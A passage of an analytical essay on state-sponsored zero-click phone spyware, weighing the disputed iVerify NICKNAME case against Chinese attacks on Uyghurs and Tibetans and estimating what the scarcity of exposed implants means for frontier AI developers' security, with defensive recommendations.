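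Detailed forensic evidence is public for only one phone. About 20 seconds after the crash, something changed a series of folders that store message attachments, and investigators later found them empty. Attackers have deleted attachments this way in confirmed spyware cases. iVerify acknowledges that a user deleting many messages at once could have caused the same changes, but considers this less likely because the changes happened outside normal business hours.

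Similar changes appeared on the phone 80 days later. According to the technical report, these also appeared 20 seconds after a crash. But its timeline shows the first changes on day 80 and the only sign of a second crash, a report sent to Apple, on day 81. If the timeline is right, the second episode is weaker evidence than the report's text suggests.

iVerify has "moderate confidence" that somebody tried to exploit the flaw and that at least one attempt succeeded. That seems somewhat high for the second claim, since it rests on emptied folders and no implant. The researchers say that they reached the phones too late to collect data that might have revealed the rest of the attack.

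### The case for China and Apple's denial

The blog post cautiously accuses China, although the technical report does not. All the suspected victims had attracted China's attention before. Chinese hackers had already targeted some of them, including in the Salt Typhoon attacks on telephone companies. Others had business interests that mattered to the Chinese Communist Party or had campaigned against it. iVerify says this circumstantial evidence could point to the party but is not enough for a clear attribution. AP reports that the attackers left no clues about who they were.

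Such a broad set of links to China would fit many prominent people in politics, media and technology, who also interest other governments. The links would be more persuasive if iVerify had shown that they were rare among similar users whose phones did not show the crash.

Apple's threat notification may even count against a link to China, since Apple describes these alerts as warnings about mercenary spyware. If the official's notification concerned the suspected NICKNAME attack, a vendor may have supplied the tool. If it concerned a different attack, it is weak evidence that anyone exploited NICKNAME.

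Apple rejects the whole theory. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, said data from Apple's devices pointed to an ordinary software bug, which the company had fixed in iOS 18.3. He said iVerify had not provided "meaningful technical evidence" and that Apple knew of no credible sign of an attack. Apple has data from far more phones than iVerify does, so its view deserves weight. But it also has an interest in reassuring customers and did not publish the data. Figures showing what share of these crashes occurred on ordinary users' phones would directly test iVerify's main argument.

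Outside support for iVerify's findings is not very specific. iVerify says that several independent experts, including Patrick Wardle of the Objective-By-The-Sea foundation, reviewed the findings and concluded that phone hacking is real and happening in the United States. That could be true even if no one exploited this flaw. According to Axios, iVerify also consulted several large technology companies and four EU government bodies, but Axios does not report what they concluded.

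Rocky Cole of iVerify told Axios that Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that restricts risky features, could probably have prevented the infections. But iVerify's researchers wrote in their technical report that they could not verify whether the setting affected the flaw. The company's public statements about the number of phones also went beyond its technical evidence.

### Why the cases came out so differently

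| | Uyghur websites | Tibetan leaders | NICKNAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim had to do | Open a page | Tap a link | Nothing, if it was an attack |
| Selection of targets | Every vulnerable iPhone that visited | Individuals | Individuals, if it was an attack |
| Found by | Google and Volexity | TibCERT and the Citizen Lab | iVerify |
| Tools recovered | Five iPhone exploit chains and an implant | Nine exploit sets and two implants | None |
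| Link to China | Widely accepted | Widely accepted | Circumstantial |

The Uyghur and Tibetan cases rule out a simple version of the third explanation, that a strong state's phone attacks stay hidden because the state is strong. The attackers had iPhone zero-days, yet investigators recovered their exploits and implants. NICKNAME fits the idea that attacks on officials and executives leave less public evidence, but only if it was an attack. If Apple is right that it wasn't, the table has no Chinese attack on prominent people to compare with the others.

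Even if iVerify is right, the cases differ in several ways besides their victims, the most important probably being how the attack arrived. As with Coruna, researchers could collect the exploits from web pages instead of finding an infected phone. A zero-click attack on a Tibetan activist might have left as little evidence as NICKNAME did.

Attackers may also have been less careful when targeting minorities. Poison Carp's old exploits, copied code and unencrypted traffic fit this, as does the use of a police contractor. A state loses little if exiles discover that it spies on them, and may even want them to feel watched. It has more to lose if foreign officials discover the spying, so it might assign a better team to them. It would then be hard to tell whether attacks were exposed because of who the victims were or because the attackers were careless, since the choice of victim would determine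 how careful the attackers were.

Better phone security is another possible explanation. Since iOS 14, Apple has passed incoming iMessage data through BlastDoor, a separate sandbox that checks it before the rest of the system uses it. Such defences make exploits scarcer and give attackers more reason to save them for a few valuable targets. That could explain why later attacks on Uyghurs and Tibetans relied so much on fake apps. It does less to explain why iVerify recovered no implant, since the Citizen Lab has continued to identify Pegasus on phones with these protections.

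A confirmed Chinese zero-click attack on Uyghur or Tibetan phones would make the comparison much fairer. If investigators found several such attacks but none on officials' phones that they had checked just as thoroughly, the victims' identity would explain exposure more convincingly than the method of delivery.

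## What the rarity of exposed state implants means for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, have secrets that rival states want. Yet none of the eleven zero-click phone cases is a confirmed attack on their staff. The closest is NICKNAME. In that case, iVerify found suspicious crashes on the phones of people at AI companies, among others, but Apple attributes the crashes to an ordinary bug.

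How much the rarity of exposed state implants should reassure a developer depends on how likely a real attack would have been to become public. If a skilled agency wouldn't get caught, a developer could reasonably ignore the record.

### How much the silence should reassure a company

Let q be the chance that a real campaign to hack a company's staff phones would have become public by now. Suppose the company starts out thinking that such a campaign is as likely as not, so its prior is 50%. If there was no campaign, silence is certain, leaving aside false reports. If there was one, the chance of silence is 1 − q. Bayes' rule then gives:

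P(campaign, given silence) = 0.5(1 − q) / [0.5(1 − q) + 0.5] = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

If q is 5%, silence lowers the probability of a campaign from 50% to about 49%. If q is 80%, the probability falls to about 17%. The 50% prior is only an illustration, because nobody outside the agencies knows how often they target AI companies. The table therefore includes a sceptical company and a worried one.

| q | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
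|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 10% | about 49% | about 90% |
| 20% | about 8% | about 44% | about 88% |
| 50% | about 5% | about 33% | about 82% |
| 80% | about 2% | about 17% | about 64% |

If q is 5%, finding no campaign barely changes each company's estimate of the chance that it is under attack. However low q is, finding nothing can't raise that chance, so a company that believes it is under attack needs some other reason to think so.

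### Which q fits the staff of an AI company?

An attack can become public without the attacker's name, so q depends only on traces, examination and publication.

An agency could probably learn a lot about a developer by hacking a few dozen executives, senior researchers and system administrators. If each infection has an illustrative 0.1% chance of exposure (q), the chance that at least one of 30 is exposed is about 3%. The agency's own tool also matches no known fingerprint. If the agency used Pegasus instead, Apple might warn the targets and the Citizen Lab could recognise the traces, so q would be much higher.

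An engineer who thinks her phone is infected will probably take it to her employer's security team, which has less reason to publish than a university laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, so they have a motive not to alarm investors. OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that it had found a listening device in its office, but by then there was a suspect to prosecute. When an implant is sent from abroad, the police usually have nobody to arrest, so the case may never reach a court.

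Kaspersky is a counterexample, since it published what it found on its own staff's phones. But a company that sells malware detection gains much more from publishing such findings than an AI company would.

The third explanation lowers q if agencies leave fewer traces, and it lowers the prior if they have easier ways to get the same information and so less reason to hack phones. A company that believes only the claim about easier ways should worry less about its phones and more about those other methods.

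Missing names, the fourth explanation, don't lower q by themselves. But q does fall when security companies quietly remove a friendly state's malware, because the attack never becomes public.

Exposure can also take years. The Triangulation attackers went unnoticed for about four years, and the traces on Giorgia Linardi's iPhone for five. A campaign against an AI company that began in 2026 would have had little time to come to light.

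As a rough illustration, suppose an agency's campaign has a 40% chance of leaving recognisable traces, there is a 30% chance that somebody then examines them, and a 40% chance that the examiner publishes. Then q is about 5%, and raising all three chances to 60% makes it about 22%. A q between 5% and 20% therefore seems reasonable for an agency that uses its own tool against AI staff, and in that range the absence of public reports is very weak evidence of safety. For a vendor's spyware, q could easily be 50% or more, and that absence would be stronger evidence.

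A company that examines its own phones doesn't have to rely on what others publish. If its checks would have found half of all campaigns, clean results would lower its estimated chance of having been targeted from, say, 50% to 33%.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The best-documented recent case of suspected spying at an AI company involved a hidden recorder. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined it had been there for about two days. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October.

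The criminal complaint alleges that Alfozan planned to plant more devices. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that an unattended bag in another room held a similar recorder along with his wallet and identification. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken source code, customer data or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

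Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, but they told the court in October that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes their filing, which left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both.

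By late November the spying theory looked weaker. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at present. But at the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for 20 January 2027.

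Whatever the motive, the recorder was in a room where a hacked phone would also be useful. OpenAI's staff could find the recorder because it was a physical object. An implant on an executive's phone could have recorded the same meetings without anyone having to place a device in the room.

### Other break-ins and the former employees' complaints

A Reuters investigation carried by NDTV describes several other cases. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. By the end of 2023 an outsider had broken into OpenAI and taken details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the intruder reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service.

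Two security start-ups said they also got into AI companies' systems in 2026. Hacktron AI said three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks.

In October, Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gave a milder account, saying the data included some business contact information and basic user account records.

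Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. They said the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Most of the code was in one repository, and anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. Three of the five said OpenAI had not regularly checked its internal tools for security flaws.

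OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository contains no model weights. It also said it now regularly reviews its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources said a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security work in August. The complaints and the reply may both be accurate, since many of the complaints concern earlier years.

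The companies evidently expect spies, although the scenarios they use in training are not recorded incidents. In training sessions, OpenAI has told employees about a stranger who befriends a colleague at a playground and turns out to be a spy, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. It has also warned of strangers who offer money or sex. It tells staff to wipe whiteboards, use privacy screens on public transport and leave clothes with the company's logo at the office. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

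### "90% sure"

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, went much further on a podcast in October, saying he was "90% sure" China had spies in both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He named no one, and Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro” de que* (2026) reports that he said he was not a specialist in security procedures and did not want a witch hunt.

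Coxon offered no evidence, according to 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, a Taiwanese report relaying the South China Morning Post. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible. Coxon had worked at both companies and said colleagues discussed the subject, sometimes as a joke. That makes his opinion worth knowing, but the 90% measures his confidence and is not an estimate from data.

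Other claims are also hard to check. The consultant Randy Watt told the Journal that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but he gave no basis for the ratio, and his firm sells security assessments. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a study by Gladstone AI, which advises the US government. Gladstone says it learned from officials and data centre operators of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which somebody stole intellectual property. It didn't name the company.

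None of the documented incidents involved a phone implant but, as with the phone cases, we only know about the incidents that were exposed. These came to light because there was a suspect to prosecute, an object to find or a start-up that wanted credit for getting in, and a successful implant might provide none of these.

### What a hacked phone would give an agency

An implant with full control of a phone can read Signal messages, listen to meetings, copy whiteboard photos and track where the owner goes. The contacts and calendar show who works on what, and therefore whom to target next.

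Many companies also confirm an employee's logins through her phone, by sending a one-time code or asking her to approve the login there. An attacker who has her password and controls her phone may be able to log in as her. The attacker may also be able to reset other passwords through email accounts on the phone.

Private messages can reveal debts, affairs, illnesses or anger at an employer. An agency could use these to blackmail an employee into becoming an insider, or to work out who might accept an offer. An investigator who later caught the insider might never learn that the agency had chosen him through a phone attack.

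This matters because much of what an AI company knows can be passed on in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal a valuable "algorithmic insight", meaning a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better. The report also cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stealing such insights could save a thief a lot of time, but only if the thief had the computing power, data and engineers to use them.

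Model weights, by contrast, are huge files on guarded servers, and no employee needs them on her phone. For example, a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, as much data as about 140,000 hours of speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second.

To steal a model's weights, an attacker who had hacked a phone would still have to get into the company's network, reach an account with permission to read the files, and copy them out without setting off an alarm. The phone can help with the first step, perhaps by supplying a login. China's disputed account of the attack on its time service describes attackers moving from an administrator's phone to an office computer. But the later steps depend on the company's servers, and good controls there can stop an attacker who has hacked employees' phones.

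### What security standards require for staff phones

RAND's 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues offers the most detailed public standard for protecting model weights. It sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. From level 2 upwards, the standard calls for keeping weights only on servers, not on laptops or other local devices.

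Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to insights in July 2026, with advice from 20 experts. Several of their measures apply to phones or would affect them:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that affect phones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Skilled individual hackers making moderate efforts | Central management of mobile devices; no sensitive insights over insecure channels |
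| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No personal devices for AI research; locked-down email on phones; periodic deep inspection of highly sensitive devices |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Stronger security on mobile devices; no outside devices in secure research areas |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | No sharing of insights outside approved areas; no remote work on them |

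The levels are cumulative. RAND makes a weaker claim for the highest one, saying only that such a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those operations.

RAND assigns a level 3 attacker a budget of up to $1 million for an operation, and a level 4 attacker up to $10 million. A zero-click chain for a modern iPhone often costs millions, which suggests that it is mostly a tool for attackers at level 4 and above, although an attacker who already owns a chain doesn't have to pay for it again.

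Most developers may not have reached that level. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few adopting some level 4 measures. This was the speaker's personal estimate of how well labs secure model weights, and the companies don't publish the details needed to confirm it.

The companies have disclosed little about how they protect staff phones. The Journal's account of OpenAI's training covers whiteboards, logos and overheard conversations but not hacked phones. OpenAI's replies to Reuters concern code repositories and internal tools. Neither shows whether OpenAI inspects phones or keeps them out of certain meetings.

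### Does the risk of exposure deter an agency?

An attacker can lose its exploits when its implant is exposed, as happened in Triangulation. If that loss were enough to deter attackers, a company could protect itself just by being good at finding implants.

The financial cost of exposure alone looks too small to deter an agency. Suppose an exploit chain costs $5 million and exposure makes it worthless. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $250,000. At 50% it is $2.5 million, a quarter of the budget RAND assumes for a standard operation by a leading state. An agency that expected to learn how a rival trains its best models would probably accept either loss.

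The agency loses more from exposure if it uses the same exploit chain in other operations. Being caught at an AI company could then also end the agency's access to a foreign ministry or a terrorist group. A careful agency might decide not to risk its best tool at a company full of engineers. But it could still use a less valuable exploit against staff with out-of-date phones, or recruit an employee, so good detection may do more to change the agency's method than to prevent the attack.

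Past exposures rarely stopped determined attackers for long. NSO Group found new ways into the iPhone, the attackers Google caught in 2020 replaced a Chrome flaw after it was patched, and someone kept developing code related to Triangulation's. Charrier and colleagues report that Intellexa has also adapted its tools and still supplies very capable spyware to customers who can pay.

These examples make attackers seem better at recovering than they are, because investigators only see the ones who came back. An agency that lost its tools and gave up on a target would leave no second case to find. The counterterrorism operation that Google shut down may have ended this way, since nobody has publicly reported that it resumed.

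### Will AI make lost exploits cheaper to replace?

Charrier and colleagues expect AI to speed up the search for flaws and the writing of exploits. If an agency can replace an exploit chain in weeks instead of a year, it loses less time and money when one is exposed. Stolen source code could also make new flaws easier to find. The same review describes a 2025 campaign in which hackers linked to China took intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code that they could search for flaws.

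But defenders can use the same methods. Apple has its own source code and can test new software before it ships. If it finds and fixes a flaw first, no attacker can use that flaw on an updated phone. If AI helps Apple more than it helps the agencies, working chains will become rarer and harder to replace.

Even in that case, exposure might deter agencies less. Losing an exploit that would have worked for three years is serious, but losing one matters little if Apple's own tools would probably have found it within two months. An agency might as well use such an exploit quickly and on more people. That would give investigators more chances to catch it, but the agency would have less to lose each time.

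The 2025 figures don't show which effect is stronger. Google's zero-day count is still within the 60 to 100 range of the past several years, and the evidence about AI is only a forecast. A fall in the price of iPhone chains, or shorter gaps between a patch and the same attackers' next new exploit, would be better evidence that exploits are getting easier to replace.

### Limiting what an implant can reach

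The most dependable measure is to leave phones outside the rooms where people discuss the most valuable secrets. This works just as well against an implant that nobody can detect, and it also covers visitors' phones. It is inconvenient, though, and it doesn't lower the chance of infection. It protects only what people say in those rooms, not what researchers say at home, in cafés or on the way to work.

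Similarly, a company can stop using phones to approve access to its most sensitive systems. Staff can log in with a physical security key that works only when connected to the right computer. An attacker who hacks an employee's phone then gets neither the key nor a code to type in. The company would also have to make sure that an employee who loses her key can't get back in with a text message, because an attacker would use that route instead.

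### Making phones harder to hack

Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting, blocks many kinds of message attachment and some contact from strangers, which removes much of the code that a zero-click message could attack. It is free but makes the phone less convenient, so a company might require it only for executives, leading researchers and administrators. Attackers can still look for flaws in the features that remain.

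Newer memory protections address a different stage of the attack. On phones with memory tagging, the processor labels pieces of memory and checks that a program uses each one with the matching label. When an exploit tries to use memory that the program has already released, the labels usually don't match and the program stops. This can also leave a crash log, so the protection may make infection less likely and detection more likely.

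Charrier and colleagues attribute about 35% of the zero-days of 2025 to memory-safety flaws like these, which were especially common in browsers and operating system kernels. Other zero-days come from flaws in a program's design, which memory tagging doesn't prevent. The review also reports that some attackers have responded to better defences by settling for access to a single app, which may be enough for a thief who wants a researcher's messages.

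### Checking phones and sharing the results

Regular forensic checks raise the chance that a company learns of an attack, but by less than they would if each check were independent. Six independent checks, each with a 20% chance of recognising an infected phone, would have a 74% chance of recognising it at least once. If the method can't detect a particular implant, however, all six checks will miss it.

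False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Suppose a company has 3,000 phones, five of them infected, and the check wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The first round would find one real infection and raise about 30 false alarms. Someone would have to investigate them all, and the dispute between iVerify and Apple shows how hard that can be even with one crash pattern.

A company should therefore keep old diagnostic files and backups. When Kaspersky published the traces of Triangulation, anyone with backups from the previous four years could search them for the same signs. A company that keeps only current data can't search its past records when an attack is discovered years later. The files contain private information, so employees would need clear rules about who may open them and why.

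Sharing findings would make each company's checks more useful to the others. If an agency used the same implant against five AI companies, and each company had an independent 5% chance of finding and publishing it, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 23%. A company that found the implant could also share its traces so the others could search their own phones for them.

Private sharing protects the participants, but outsiders learn nothing from it. Governments currently can't tell whether AI companies that report no attacks have found any. To make the absence of public reports informative, companies would have to promise in advance to publish confirmed attacks within, say, six months, with or without the attacker's name, unless the police ask for more time. With a policy like that and regular checks, q could rise well above 20%.

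### The case for spending on insiders and networks first

Many security specialists would rank phone implants below other threats, and the RAND study supports them. Its experts consistently named human intelligence, including the use of employees who talk too freely, as the most serious threat to insights. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit stolen passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and software from outside suppliers. These weaknesses are much cheaper to exploit than an iPhone, and fixing them stops many more attackers than protecting phones does.

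The incidents at AI companies support the same conclusion. They involved an employee who copied documents, an engineer accused of planting a recorder, and outsiders who got into chat channels and code. If thousands of people can read a company's main code repository, restricting that access is probably a better use of its next million dollars than examining phones.

Known incidents are a poor guide to hidden ones, but this applies equally to recruited insiders and quiet network intrusions, many of which must also go unnoticed. The possibility of hidden phone attacks is therefore no reason to move phones to the top of the list.

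A better argument for some early spending on phone security is that much of it also protects against other threats. If researchers can see only the projects they work on, an attacker learns less from a hacked phone, a bribed employee or a stolen password. Security keys stop ordinary password thieves as well as intelligence services. Lockdown Mode for a hundred people and a rule against phones in a few meeting rooms cost little. Routine forensic checks of every phone cost more and can wait until the company has dealt with its more obvious weaknesses.

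Frontier AI developers shouldn't wait indefinitely to protect their staff's phones, because phones become a more attractive target as developers close the easier routes to their secrets. An agency that can get those secrets from a chat channel has little reason to risk a zero-click exploit on a developer's staff.
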